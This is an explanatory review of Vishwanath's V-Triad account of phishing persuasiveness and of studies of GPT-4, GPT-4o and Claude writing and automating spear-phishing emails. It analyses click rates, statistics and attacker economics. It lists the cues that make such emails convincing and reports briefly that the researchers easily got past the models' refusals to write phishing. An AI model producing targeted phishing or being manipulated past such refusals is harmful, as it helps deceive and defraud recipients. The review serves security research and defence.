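# Vishwanath's V-Triad and the evidence on AI-generated phishing

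## What is the V-Triad, and where does it come from?

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a link, open a file or give up information such as a password. Most phishing emails go out in bulk with the same text. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to a particular person or small group, which usually takes some research. Researchers, and companies that test their staff with fake phishing emails, mostly measure success by the click-through rate, the share of recipients who click a link. Cedarbaum (2023), in *Can Better Training Reduce the Success Rate of Phishing Attacks?*, traces the word in its present sense to AOL's messaging systems in the 1990s, where hackers posed as AOL employees to get users' passwords. He also cites estimates from Google and the US cybersecurity agency CISA that phishing plays a part in at least 90 percent of data breaches.

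The V-Triad is an account of what makes a phishing email persuasive. Its three parts are credibility (how much a message looks like it comes from a legitimate source), compatibility (how well it fits the recipient's work, routines, interests and timing) and customizability (roughly, how closely it behaves as the user expects). It comes from Arun Vishwanath, a social scientist who taught communication at the University at Buffalo and then founded a security consultancy, Avant Research Group. Researchers at Harvard and elsewhere, including Vishwanath, later used the V-Triad to write phishing emails by hand and tested language models against them.

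Vishwanath wrote *The Weakest Link* (MIT Press, 2022) for a different purpose, mainly to help people who defend organisations diagnose their risk. In an interview with the podcast KBKast, he said the book is meant to show who in an organisation is at risk from social engineering (attacks that manipulate people instead of breaking software), how great the risk is, and why those people are at risk. He argues that most companies never find out why. They send a test email, count the clicks and give the clickers more training, although one person may have clicked because of a mistaken idea about attachments and another because they answer email by reflex. He compares this to a doctor who hands out pills without examining anyone. His own remedies sometimes don't involve training. In Barclay Damon's *Social Engineering* (2023), a law firm's podcast, he described companies where he had employees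 with bad email habits read their email on iPads, which kept the habit away from the main computers.

### The psychology behind it

The diagnosis rests on the Suspicion, Cognition and Automaticity Model. Vishwanath, Harrison and Ng (2016) built it in *Suspicion, cognition, and automaticity model of phishing susceptibility* to account for the cognitive, preconscious and automatic processes that can lead someone to fall for a phishing email. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed poor thinking about the message. Vishwanath and his colleagues added email habits because evidence showed that people fell into patterns of email use that soon weakened the effects of training. The model focuses on what raises or suppresses suspicion, because a recipient who feels uneasy about an email may stop and check it, while one who feels nothing probably won't.

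It starts with cyber risk beliefs, a person's ideas about how risky particular online actions are. Many of these ideas are wrong in predictable ways. Vishwanath told Barclay Damon that about 80 percent of the people he has surveyed think a PDF is safer than a Word document, generally because a PDF is harder to edit. But how easy a file is to edit doesn't affect whether an attacker can hide something harmful in it. He counts about 15 such beliefs that strongly affect how closely people look at a message.

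*Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a field experiment on phishing risks by other researchers, describes two ways that beliefs affect suspicion. Someone who thinks of email as risky is more suspicious to begin with. They also rely less on heuristic processing (snap judgments from cues such as a familiar logo) and more on systematic processing (thinking through what the message contains). This closer reading gives them more chances to notice something wrong, which makes them more suspicious still.

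People who check email habitually, on a phone or between other tasks, may click before any belief affects their decision. In a 2016 slide deck for the Black Hat security conference, Vishwanath showed habits as a separate path to victimization, influenced by personality and work routines. He recommended correcting faulty beliefs or changing bad habits, depending on the cause.

He and his colleagues mostly tested these ideas by sending people simulated attacks, reasoning that people in a laboratory know they are looking for phishing and so are far warier than they are at their own inbox. *Profitable phishing schemes slyly tinker with our heads, then rip us off* (Donovan, 2015) describes one of these studies, which came out before the full model. The researchers emailed 125 undergraduates about a supposed fault in their student accounts, with a short deadline for fixing it. Forty-nine students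 responded at once and another 36 after a reminder, 68 percent in all. They then filled in a questionnaire on how they had processed the message. Vishwanath thought the logos and personal-sounding text made students feel they were dealing with a real person, which lowered distrust and encouraged quick judgments. The response rate alone cannot establish that, since Donovan mentions no comparison group that got a plainer email.

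In *Examining the Distinct Antecedents of E-Mail Habits*, Vishwanath (2015) found that heuristic processing and email habits together increased the likelihood of victimization fourfold in a simulated attack. Systematic processing reduced it only a little.

Another experiment suggests that thinking hard about an email may not protect people who overlook details such as the sender. In *Individual processing of phishing emails*, Harrison, Svetieva and Vishwanath describe sending fake phishing emails to 194 students in 2016 or shortly before. They varied whether the email threatened a loss or promised a reward, and whether it contained language errors. Forty-seven percent of the students entered private information into a fake web form, and threat or reward made no difference. The students most at risk combined low attention to the email's details with high elaboration, meaning that they thought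 a good deal about the message and connected it with what they already knew.

Later work by other teams mostly supports the basic directions of the effects in the model. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Frauenstein and colleagues, in which social media habits encouraged heuristic processing and both raised susceptibility. It also summarises a 2025 study by Bera and Kim, in which systematic processing made people more accurate at spotting phishing. The model's components therefore look sound, but how much protection careful reading gives is much less settled.

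### The three parts

The V-Triad describes the same encounter from the attacker's side. If suspicion protects the recipient, the attacker needs a message that doesn't arouse it. Vishwanath told Barclay Damon that he and his colleagues looked at more than 20,000 attacks and "worked backwards" to find what the successful ones had in common. He wanted to use the answer to make better test emails. A company learns little about its staff from a test so crude that nobody falls for it, or so convincing that everybody does. He said some companies with click-through rates under 1 percent on their own tests reached 25 percent on his.

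Vishwanath gives the method a chapter in his book. A 2024 paper by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, briefly describes the three parts, with examples from his work. Credibility is the most familiar of the three. An email is credible if it looks legitimate to the recipient. Typical cues are a well-known brand's logo and the recipient's own name, which people rely on when they process an email heuristically.

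Compatibility is whether it makes sense for this person to get this message now. A tax notice in tax season is compatible, and so is an email that resembles a routine process at the recipient's workplace. Heiding and colleagues give the example of a message with a link to next semester's course schedule. If it reaches a student at a different university, the name and design may be flawless, so the email is credible, but the student has no reason to receive it and will most likely ignore it. A student at the right university who has been waiting for the schedule may click straight away. The text is identical in both cases, so compatibility can't be judged from the email alone, and expecting a message is weak evidence that it is genuine.

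Customizability is harder to define, and the explanations of it do not quite agree. Heiding and colleagues define it as whether a website or email behaves as people expect when they interact with it, for example whether a login prompt responds in the usual way. They consider it slightly more relevant to websites than to emails. On the podcast, Vishwanath said that some elements of legitimate messages change from one message to the next, and that people stop checking these elements because they expect them to change. His example was the notice that arrives when someone shares an online document. The sender's address may be a string of characters instead of the colleague's own address, and regular users have learned to ignore this. Cedarbaum, summarising the book, says that fields such as the sender name or subject line suggest to recipients that the email has been customized for them.

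The first two readings are consistent if customizability concerns the variable parts of a message. A reader could compare a company's logo with the original, but a login alert or a request for permission has no single correct form, so people judge it by whether it behaves roughly as such things usually do. Cedarbaum's reading is closer to ordinary personalisation and fits less well, although it involves some of the same fields.

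Customizability also overlaps with credibility. The 2024 paper lists imitating a known sender under credibility, but differing sender addresses under customizability. (It also introduces its customizability cues as ways to increase "compatibility", presumably a slip.) It may help to separate the two by their effect on the reader. Credibility cues such as a familiar logo make an email look right, while customizability is why a strange sender address sometimes doesn't make it look wrong.

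### A conflicting definition

A later paper, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the triad three different parts: visibility, vulnerability and volatility. Visibility is how salient a message is and how easy it is to take in. Vulnerability refers to the mental shortcuts and circumstances that make a person more likely to comply. Volatility refers to pressures, such as urgency or strong emotion, that disrupt deliberate thought. Vishwanath co-wrote both papers, and both cite *The Weakest Link*.

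The two lists differ in meaning. Vulnerability describes the recipient more than the message, and nothing in the later list corresponds to customizability. The earlier version has much better support. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), the preprint of the 2024 paper, contains it, Vishwanath gave the same three parts in his 2023 interview, and Cedarbaum reports them from the book. The 2026 paper also uses the older vocabulary when it describes how two of its authors edited AI-written emails. They worked on "credibility and relevance" and cited the V-Triad for both. So credibility, compatibility and customizability are almost certainly the right three. The later terms may have become associated with the name because they all begin with V, but that is a guess.

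### Cialdini's principles

The 2026 paper pairs the V-Triad with an older and better-known list, psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence. These are reciprocity (people feel obliged to repay favours), consistency (they like to stick to earlier commitments), social proof (they follow what others do), authority, liking and scarcity. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (2019) illustrates them with text from real phishing emails.

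Cialdini's six principles concern persuasion in general, and an honest fundraiser can use all of them. They give people reasons to say yes, while most of the V-Triad concerns reasons not to doubt, which only a deceiver has to worry about. Heiding and colleagues consider Cialdini's principles, as used in another phishing framework, to overlap with credibility. That seems right for authority, since a message from a respected person looks more legitimate. It fits scarcity less well, because an offer that is about to run out can still look fake. Compatibility has no close counterpart among the six, though liking comes nearest when an email touches on the recipient's interests.

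Attackers can use both lists at once, as the human experts in the 2026 study did. The email they wrote drew on authority and scarcity as well as the V-Triad, so its click-through rate cannot be attributed to the V-Triad alone.

### Rules without weights

Heiding and colleagues call the V-Triad "a set of rules" for writing phishing emails by hand. In their summary, it is a checklist of cues under three headings. They give no formula, no weights for comparing cues such as a familiar brand and good timing, and no procedure for scoring an email, so two people could follow the rules faithfully and produce emails of quite different quality.

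The book contains a scoring method, but it apparently doesn't add up the three parts. Vishwanath told Barclay Damon that he gives each test email a baseline score from 0 to 100 before sending it. According to Cedarbaum, the baseline comes from two questions that the company asks its IT staff or a few users outside the test. They judge the finished email by rating from 0 to 10 how suspicious an average colleague would be of it, and they explain the rating in full sentences. An analyst can then sort the explanations by the components of the suspicion model.

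Cedarbaum compares this with the Phish Scale, which researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed in 2020. The scale combines the number of phishing cues in an email with how well the email fits the recipients' workplace. Its designers tried it in seven workplace exercises and found some support for their predictions. Cedarbaum thinks Vishwanath was less clear about the scope of his own testing, and writes that the book "rarely offers more than anecdotal accounts" of experiments at particular organisations.

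Working backwards from successful attacks is a reasonable way to find candidate features, but failed attacks may have had the same features, and Vishwanath did not say in the August 2023 interview how he compared the two. The V-Triad's headings are also broad enough to explain almost any click after the fact. A better test is to send people both emails that follow the V-Triad's rules and emails that a person or an AI wrote without them. Vishwanath said in the same interview that he was already running such a comparison on students, against an AI-based attack.

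## Did emails built on the V-Triad beat emails written by GPT-4?

They did in 2023, in what was presumably the comparison Vishwanath had mentioned. An email that researchers wrote by hand, following the V-Triad, got clicks from at least 69 percent of recipients, compared with at least 30 percent for one written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Heiding and colleagues published the results in the journal IEEE Access in March 2024. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, but the researchers sent only one email for each method, so the result may owe as much to those particular emails as to the methods.

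### How the experiment worked

The team recruited volunteers through university email lists and flyers on and around university campuses. *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, the version presented at Black Hat in August 2023, names the university as Harvard. On the sign-up form, the team told people to expect targeted marketing emails, but not that these would be phishing emails or that it would track clicks. It also asked about their activities, the brands they had recently bought from, and the newsletters and other emails they received. Bots filled in the form too, so the researchers removed anyone who finished it in under 30 seconds, since most people needed four or five minutes. That left 112 participants, each of whom would get a $5 Amazon gift card at the end of the study.

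The answers varied too much to suggest an obvious theme. The researchers also wanted to give everyone the same offer to make the comparison fairer, and they chose a Starbucks gift card. Starbucks was not especially popular. It was among the brands that more than 5 percent of participants named, while over 60 percent named Amazon, which the question had given as an example.

The team then randomly assigned the participants to four groups of about 28:

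- The control group got an existing phishing email aimed at Starbucks customers.
- The GPT-4 group got an email that the model wrote from a one-sentence request.
- The V-Triad group got an email that the researchers wrote by hand.
- The combined group got an email that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers steered and edited, using the V-Triad.

Heiding and colleagues built the V-Triad email by turning each part of the model into a few features. For credibility, they added a logo, shortened the text and cleaned up the language. For compatibility, they addressed students of the recipient's own university, used the recipient's name and relied on the brand's appeal. For customizability, they included an unsubscribe link and a button for claiming the card, which people expect in a promotional email.

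The researchers also added a logo to the combined email. They tried several requests and lengths until the text read well and mentioned both the university and the brand. They list no customizability features for this email, although the copy in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* has the same kind of button and unsubscribe link.

All four emails went out around midday from one researcher's Gmail account, under a Starbucks-themed sender name. Anyone who didn't click got the same email again three days later, so the click-through rates reflect up to two chances to click. A footer in every email said the email was part of a university study and did not come from Starbucks. People who clicked saw an explanation straight away, and the researchers asked them why they had clicked. The others got a similar question about a week after the emails.

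### The click-through rates

Heiding and colleagues report each result as a range because they calculated it in two ways. The low figure includes everyone in the group, while the high figure leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered the later survey. All the participants had said they wanted the gift card, so the researchers suspected that those who never claimed it seldom checked their email. Excluding them left 77 of the 112 participants.

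| Email | Clicked, counting everyone | Clicked, leaving out inactive people | People left out (estimate) | 95% interval for the first rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19% | 28% | 9 | 8–36% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% | 9 | 15–47% |
| V-Triad | 69% | 79% | 4 | 49–82% |
| GPT-4 with V-Triad | 43% | 81% | 13 | 27–61% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's published percentages, assuming 28 people in each group, and do not appear in the paper itself. The interval is roughly the range of true click-through rates that would fit the result. The group sizes must have varied a little, since no whole number of clicks out of 28 gives 19, 30 or 69 percent. Still, the estimated numbers of people left out add up to 35, exactly the difference between 112 and 77.

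The second way of counting can only raise the rates, because it excludes only people who didn't click. Some of them probably never saw the email, as the researchers thought. Others may have seen it, distrusted it, and ignored the follow-up message for the same reason. The rate among people who saw the email is therefore probably between the two figures.

The V-Triad email beat the GPT-4 email on both counts. If the two had been equally persuasive, a gap as wide as 69 to 30 percent would have occurred by chance less than 1% of the time.

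It is much less clear that GPT-4 did better than the control. The intervals for those two emails overlap heavily, and the 11-point gap amounts to only about three people. Some later readers have overstated this comparison. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) write that the 2023 experiment showed emails from language models to be significantly more convincing than standard templates. They quote only the high figures, 44 percent for GPT-4 and 79 percent for the V-Triad.

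The researchers considered their sample large enough because they had calculated in advance that 100 to 125 people would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a large effect. That is a reasonable defence of the main result, since the gap between the V-Triad and GPT-4 was large, but not of the results with smaller gaps. The team had also planned for more people. The description of their Black Hat talk in Redefining CyberSecurity's *Hacking Humans Using LLMs with Fredrik Heiding* (2023) mentions 200 participants.

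### Did the combination match the V-Triad?

Heiding and colleagues write in their introduction that the combined approach did as well as humans or better, but in their conclusion they write "almost as well or better". The high figures support the claim, with 81 percent for the combination and 79 percent for the V-Triad alone, but the low figures do not, with 43 percent for the combination and 69 percent for the V-Triad.

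The comparison depends heavily on who was left out, and the combined group lost far more people than the V-Triad group did. By the estimates above, about 16 people in the combined group didn't click, and only about three of them answered the survey. In each of the other groups, more than half of the non-clickers answered. If three more non-clickers in the combined group had replied, its 81 percent figure would have fallen to about 67 percent.

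Random assignment should have spread people who rarely read their email fairly evenly across the groups. Perhaps many of them landed in the combined group by chance, in which case 43 percent understates how well its email worked. Or that email may have discouraged people from answering anything else from the study. We can't tell which from the published figures. The low figures seem the safer basis for comparison, because they keep the groups as the researchers randomly formed them.

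Even on the low figures, the experiment is too small to show whether the combination was worse. The two intervals, 27 to 61 percent and 49 to 82 percent, overlap, and a difference this large would occur by chance about six times in a hundred.

The evidence that the V-Triad helped GPT-4 is somewhat better. The combined email beat the plain GPT-4 email by 13 points on the low figures and 37 on the high ones. However, the 13-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the 37-point gap has the problem just described.

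### What else differed between the emails

The design looks like a two-by-two grid of emails written with or without GPT-4 and with or without the V-Triad. The team called it "factorial" in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* but dropped the word from the journal's abstract. In such a design, the control email should make the same offer as the other three without using GPT-4 or the V-Triad, but it apparently didn't. The paper cites a blog post, Sjouwerman (2014), *Scam Of The Week*, as the control's source. The post describes a nine-year-old scam in broken English about a surprise gift from a friend. The control therefore seems to have differed from the other three emails, which were versions of one offer, in its story and language as well as in how the researchers produced it.

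The V-Triad email had a logo, the university's name and an expiry date, which the GPT-4 email lacked. But the GPT-4 email had some of what the researchers count as V-Triad features, since it greeted the recipient by name and pointed to a button. Both emails also used the Starbucks brand and were sent at midday, and both choices would count as compatibility under the V-Triad. The experiment therefore compared an email with more of these features to one with fewer.

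The missing university name matters most for judging GPT-4. The researchers asked for an email to students at the university, but the model left the name out. They note that small corrections to the request solved the problem, and an almost identical request produced the combined email, which included the name. They also tried several requests before choosing the final one for the plain GPT-4 email. One more attempt could have produced an email that named the university. The 30 percent rate therefore reflects one fairly careless use of the model and is a poor guide to the best that GPT-4 could do in 2023.

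The emails also asked people to do different things. The V-Triad email asked recipients to sign in or create an account, while the combined email asked them to sign in with their university login. A familiar login page might make an offer feel more official, but a coffee chain asking for a university login might also seem odd, which could be why the combined email did worse on the low count. This is a guess, since no group got the same email without the university login.

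The same problem affects the V-Triad itself, because the researchers added features for all three parts together and never varied one alone. Most of the effect may have come from the logo, the university's name or just the shorter text. To find out, they would have needed several emails for each method, and versions with one part of the triad removed. In a slide presentation about the paper, Alan Luo also criticised the choice of control and the inconsistent way the researchers produced the emails.

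In their 2026 paper, Heiding and colleagues judge that 75 percent of their 2023 AI emails had needed changes to credibility, relevance or both. This fits the low click-through rate for GPT-4, but the researchers rated the emails themselves and knew which ones a model had written.

Another reason for caution is that Vishwanath was helping to test his own model, and the research team, not outsiders, wrote the V-Triad email. But the team did not get the result it had predicted. According to the talk description from Redefining CyberSecurity, the researchers expected GPT-4 to get about as many clicks as the V-Triad. That makes it less likely that they set out to make GPT-4 look bad, though they may still have taken more care over the email they wrote themselves.

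It is also doubtful whether the experiment tested spear phishing. Czybik and colleagues class it as generic phishing because everyone in a group got the same template, and they count it as having no human-written spear phishing for comparison. That seems fair, since the V-Triad email used the recipient's name and university but nothing about the person's work, interests or acquaintances.

### The footer and the sender

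Participants could have realized that the emails were part of a study, because the footer disclosed the research and the sender's address was a private Gmail account. Heiding and colleagues reply that only one participant mentioned the footer. They had expected this because people read email hastily. Eight participants, or 7 percent, found it strange that the address did not belong to the company. Some of these eight may have noticed only when they looked at the email again after the researchers asked them to explain their decision.

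The researchers' main defence is that every email had the same footer and address, so these shouldn't affect the differences between groups. This is mostly convincing, but it would fail if one email led people to read more closely than another, which the study didn't measure. The researchers also considered whether participants who knew each other had talked about the emails, but no participant mentioned doing so.

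The defence doesn't apply to the absolute rates. Participants had signed up for marketing emails and were waiting for a gift card when they received an email offering one. The V-Triad calls this kind of expectation compatibility, and the study created it in all four groups. The second email gave people another chance to click. The researchers think arbitrary phishing emails do worse in real life than their control did. The 69 percent is therefore not a reliable forecast for a company's own staff.

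### Why people clicked, or didn't

Heiding and colleagues sorted the participants' explanations into six topics, each with a positive and a negative side: presentation, language, the call to action (what the email urges people to do), the reasoning, the targeting and the sender. Participants cited the gift card on both sides. One person clicked because "I wanted the reward and appreciated the gift", while another was suspicious because a company "would never give away things for free".

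The researchers conclude that phishing emails and the training against them both need to be personalised to work. Their own results fit badly with the claim about phishing emails, because the V-Triad email was close to one-size-fits-all and most of the people who got it clicked. Participants' answers do show that people read the same cue differently, but not that another email would have persuaded the people who didn't click, since nobody got a second version.

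The explanations are also weaker evidence than the clicks. People who had clicked gave their reasons after learning that the email was part of a study, and the others gave theirs about a week later. Both groups may have been reconstructing a decision that took a second or two. The explanations exclude people who never answered, including most of the non-clickers in the combined group.

A more recent survey found a similar split over personal details. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 American workers rate phishing emails that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, wrote using four levels of information about their jobs. With each added level, the emails became more convincing by an average of 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. Details that matched a person's role and routines made an email more believable, while wrong or vague ones raised suspicion. The participants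 knew that the emails were simulated phishing and only stated what they would do, so the survey didn't measure how often they would really click. The same technique may work on one person and fail on another because the details are right only for the first, which is a more specific explanation than differing tastes.

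## Can AI run the whole attack as well as a human expert, and at what cost?

In a 2024 experiment, AI researched its targets, wrote the emails and sent them, and 54 percent of recipients clicked, the same rate that human experts achieved. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true difference could be large in either direction. AI was certainly much faster than a person doing the same research by hand, but estimates of how much more an attacker would earn from it are mostly guesswork.

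*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) is the first account of the experiment. Vishwanath and the security technologist Bruce Schneier worked on this experiment as well as the 2023 one. The final version appeared in the journal *Expert Systems with Applications* in 2026, with Claudio Mayrink Verdun as an additional author. The click-through rates are the same in both versions, but some of the economic estimates differ.

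### What the AI did

In 2023, people chose the theme, requested the emails and sent them. This time the team built a tool to do nearly all of this. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each target, usually reading two to five sources such as social media and workplace pages, and wrote a profile of the person's work, interests and colleagues. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the profile into an email. The tool then sent the email and recorded any click.

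People still did some of the work, including writing the long instructions that told Claude what kind of email to produce. Participants had also given their university and field when they signed up, which made it easy for the tool to find the right person even when the name was common. The team designed the tool to learn from its successes and failures but reports no test of whether it improved with use.

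The models' safety training did little to stop the researchers. Most models refused when openly asked for phishing emails, but the researchers got around this easily, and no model refused to research a target. Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would often refuse to write legitimate ones too.

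According to *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, the team's own summary, the researchers checked 51 profiles by hand. They judged 88 percent accurate and useful, 8 percent accurate but not useful, and 4 percent (two profiles) inaccurate. The tool would probably have made more mistakes if it had started with only a name.

### The four groups

The team recruited 101 people much as in 2023 and again assigned them to four groups at random.

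| Group | Clicked | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| AI with a human in the loop | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The paper gives the count for the experts. The other counts follow from its more exact percentages. (Elsewhere it lists 25 emails from AI alone and 26 with a human in the loop, but those sizes can't produce the published rates, so the two numbers are presumably swapped.)

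In the human-in-the-loop group, the AI wrote the profile and the email, and two of the authors could correct either before the email went out. They changed the text of 48 percent of the emails, mostly by only one or a few words. Fourteen people clicked in each of the two AI groups, so the changes made no visible difference.

The team adapted the control email, which advertised a research workshop, from a real spam message. They had expected fewer than 5 percent of people to click. A gap as large as the one between the control and AI alone would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so AI clearly did better than this email. But the control was a weak comparison, because it asked for up to $320 while the other emails offered a chance to take part in research. The version in the 2024 preprint also advertises a workshop starting in February 2024, although the experts' email had an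 application deadline in November of that year. If the team sent the control email as printed, the workshop had ended months earlier.

The preprint also reports that only 60 of the 101 participants were active after signing up, meaning that they clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Since 44 people clicked, only 16 of the other 57 were active. As in 2023, the researchers suggest that the real click-through rates were therefore higher. But they don't report how many inactive people were in each group, so the rates that count everyone are again safer to compare.

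### The V-Triad's changed role

The team compared the V-Triad with other methods in 2023, but in 2024 it was part of the method in every group except the control.

The experts were the authors. They used the V-Triad and Cialdini's principles to write an email from a supposed researcher at a well-known university who was seeking students for a project. For credibility, they kept the text short, chose the language carefully and used the recipient's name. For relevance, their word for compatibility, they made the project cross-disciplinary so that it would suit anyone in the group. They list no features for customizability. The team also put the V-Triad and Cialdini's principles into the AI's instructions, and the two authors who edited AI emails followed the V-Triad. For all four groups, the team sent the emails between late morning and early afternoon, a time they took from *The Weakest Link*.

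The experiment therefore doesn't test the V-Triad. To test it, the team would have needed an email that an expert or AI wrote without using it. We also can't tell whether the rules in Claude's instructions improved its emails.

### Was AI really on par with the experts?

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI performed "on par" with human experts. The rates were almost identical, but the sample was too small to show that the methods are equally effective. The 95 percent interval for the difference, calculated from the counts above, runs about 28 percentage points either way, so AI could have been much worse or much better than the experts. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points either way would take about 190 people in each group.

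As in 2023, the team chose the sample size to detect a large effect, such as the gap between AI and the control. Showing that two methods are equally good takes far more participants.

The experts and the AI also had different tasks. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, knowing only that the recipients were students or researchers. The AI wrote a separate email for each person and could mention their recent work. In about 40 percent of the survey responses from the AI groups, participants said that personalization had made the email more trustworthy, compared with about 20 percent for the experts' email and none for the control. Yet the personalized emails got no more clicks than the experts' group email.

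The researchers write that detailed personalization should work better on individual targets, and that the experts' email would probably fail with a more varied audience. Both claims are reasonable, and the experts did have an unusually easy group to write for, since a research project suits almost everyone at a university. But the experiment provides no evidence for either, because the team didn't test a varied audience or send anyone an email that an expert had researched and written for that person alone, as skilled human spear phishers usually do. The result is best read as a tie between many personal AI emails and one good general email.

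### The formatting error

A mistake in the experts' emails makes the tie harder to interpret. The link was supposed to cover a few words, but in 11 of the 24 emails it also covered the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked. Heiding and colleagues compare this 72 percent with the 54 percent for the whole expert group, which includes the same 11 people. It is more useful to compare it with the 38 percent (five of 13) among people who got the email as intended.

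The researchers suggest that the large block of linked text may have drawn attention, or that an obvious slip may have made the sender seem more human. Only one participant mentioned the error. The researchers also say the difference may be noise, and it may well be, since a gap this wide between groups of 11 and 13 would occur by chance about one time in eight.

If the error did attract clicks, the experts' email would have done worse without it, and AI would have beaten the experts by about 15 points. But that lead is based on only 13 emails without the error, so it is no better established than the tie. The mistake does show how easily these results can change, since three more or fewer clicks would have changed the experts' rate by more than 12 points.

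### Has AI improved since 2023?

The team presents the 2024 result as a large improvement over the year before, when GPT-4's email got 30 percent against 69 percent for the V-Triad email. AI had very probably improved, but these experiments are weak evidence of how much.

The 2023 email came from a one-sentence request, without personal research or the V-Triad. In 2024, Claude had a profile of each recipient and more than 2,000 characters of instructions. The 2023 email that GPT-4 wrote with help from the V-Triad is a closer match, and it got 43 percent when everyone is counted. The experts' own rate fell from 69 to 54 percent between the two years, probably because the test changed rather than their skill. The offer went from a gift card to a research position, the participants were different, and people in 2023 got a second email if they ignored the first.

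Heiding and colleagues also rated the quality of each AI email from 1 to 5, based on how much they had changed it or would have liked to change it. The share that needed no changes rose from 25 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2024. The remaining 2024 emails needed only minor changes to wording or structure.

The other 2023 emails had more serious problems, 50 percent with credibility or relevance and 25 percent with both. A sample of four emails would give percentages of 25, 50 and 25. The team cites *Devising and Detecting Phishing* as the source, and that paper prints exactly four emails written by GPT-4 alone. It contains no such ratings, so the team seems to have rated the emails later. If there were only four, a difference as large as that between 25 and 71 percent would occur by chance about one time in ten.

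The ratings also seem to depend on whether the authors were editing the emails or reviewing them afterward. The authors changed 12 of the 25 emails they could edit before sending. When they looked back at the 26 emails that AI had sent by itself, they apparently wanted to change only about three, since 71 percent of all 51 emails needed no changes. The same tool produced both sets, so the authors were probably stricter when editing was their job.

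In the preprint, Heiding and colleagues nevertheless extended the trend in a straight line to 2025 and predicted that AI would soon outperform human experts. Two years of results from such different experiments can't support that forecast. The prediction may still have been right, since the models in the experiment are now more than two years old and later ones are far more capable.

### How much time does AI save?

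To find out how long the AI's work would take a person, two of the authors researched four targets by hand and wrote an email to each. They needed about 23 minutes for the research and 10 for the email, or 34 minutes per target. The human-in-the-loop emails took an average of 2 minutes and 41 seconds of human time, the basis for the paper's claim of a 92 percent saving. The paper's economic estimates use 4 minutes and 24 seconds for this group, which would make the saving 87 percent. Without a human in the loop, each email cost about four cents in fees to the AI companies.

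Four targets is a small sample, but the saving is so large that a bigger sample is unlikely to reverse it. The saving is the strongest evidence that AI makes spear phishing cheaper, because it doesn't depend on what a click is worth.

### What would an attacker earn?

To turn saved time into money, Heiding and colleagues estimate an attacker's profit per hour, after subtracting what the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job. Their model amounts to this:

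profit per hour = (60 ÷ *t*) × (*p* × *q* × *m* − *C*) − *w*

Here *t* is the minutes spent on each email, *p* is the click-through rate and *q* is the share of clicks that bring in money. The payoff from each success is *m*, the fixed cost of an email is *C*, and *w* is the hourly wage the attacker gives up.

In the middle scenario, 2.35 percent of clicks succeed, and each success brings in $136. An AI email earns 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.72, and an expert email earns a cent more. The difference in profit comes almost entirely from speed. The researchers assume that AI takes one minute per email and the expert 30, so AI sends 60 an hour and the expert two. After fixed costs of five cents per email for AI and one cent for the expert, AI brings in about $100 an hour and the expert $3.44. Subtracting the average US hourly wage of $34.55 leaves a gain of $65.70 for AI and a loss of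 $31.10 for the expert.

The researchers repeat the calculation with other shares of paying clicks and with a global average wage of $2.25:

| Clicks that pay | Wage given up | Control | Experts | AI alone | AI with a human in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $34.55 | −$34.20 | −$33.70 | −$11.20 | −$24.60 |
| 2.35% | $34.55 | −$33.10 | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $7.40 |
| 7.9% | $34.55 | −$29.60 | −$22.90 | $309.60 | $108.80 |
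| 0.6% | $2.25 | −$1.90 | −$1.40 | $21.10 | $7.70 |
| 2.35% | $2.25 | −$0.80 | $1.20 | $98.00 | $39.70 |
| 7.9% | $2.25 | $2.70 | $9.40 | $341.90 | $141.10 |

AI alone does best in every row, though it still loses money in the first. The table doesn't support any single figure for how much more profitable AI makes phishing, although the paper's headline claim is up to 50 times. AI earns about 36 times as much as the experts in the last row and about 80 times as much in the row above it. In the other four rows the experts lose money, so a multiple would be meaningless.

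### The weakest assumptions

The model assumes the experts spend 30 minutes on every recipient, but their 54 percent click rate came from one email sent to the whole group. If they had spent 30 minutes on that email and sent it to 24 people, the time per person would have been 75 seconds. By the same formula, they would have made about $48 an hour at US wages instead of losing $31. AI would still be ahead, but not by much. Experts would need new emails for new audiences, as the researchers say, but not a new email for every person. If they did write one for every person, more than 54 percent might click.

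The control has a worse version of the same problem. The model includes 15 minutes for each generic email, although the point of generic phishing is to send one text to thousands of people.

Several other inputs are borrowed or assumed:

- The $136 payoff is an industry estimate for phishing in general.
- The shares of clicks that pay come from ordinary marketing. The lowest is for real estate, the highest is for food and drink, and 2.35 percent is the median. The researchers found no credible figures for phishing.
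- The one minute per AI email is an assumption. At five minutes, AI would lose about $14 an hour in the middle scenario at US wages.
- The model leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. The researchers acknowledge that this probably makes their profits too high.

The hourly figures also exclude the cost of building the tool, which the team estimates at $16,120 (260 hours at $62 an hour). If the attacker's own time is valued at the global average wage, AI would recover this cost after 2,832 targets if 7.9 percent of clicks brought in money, 9,878 if 2.35 percent did, and 45,860 if only 0.6 percent did. At US wages, the first two figures rise to about 3,100 and 14,700, and at the 0.6 percent rate the attacker would never break even.

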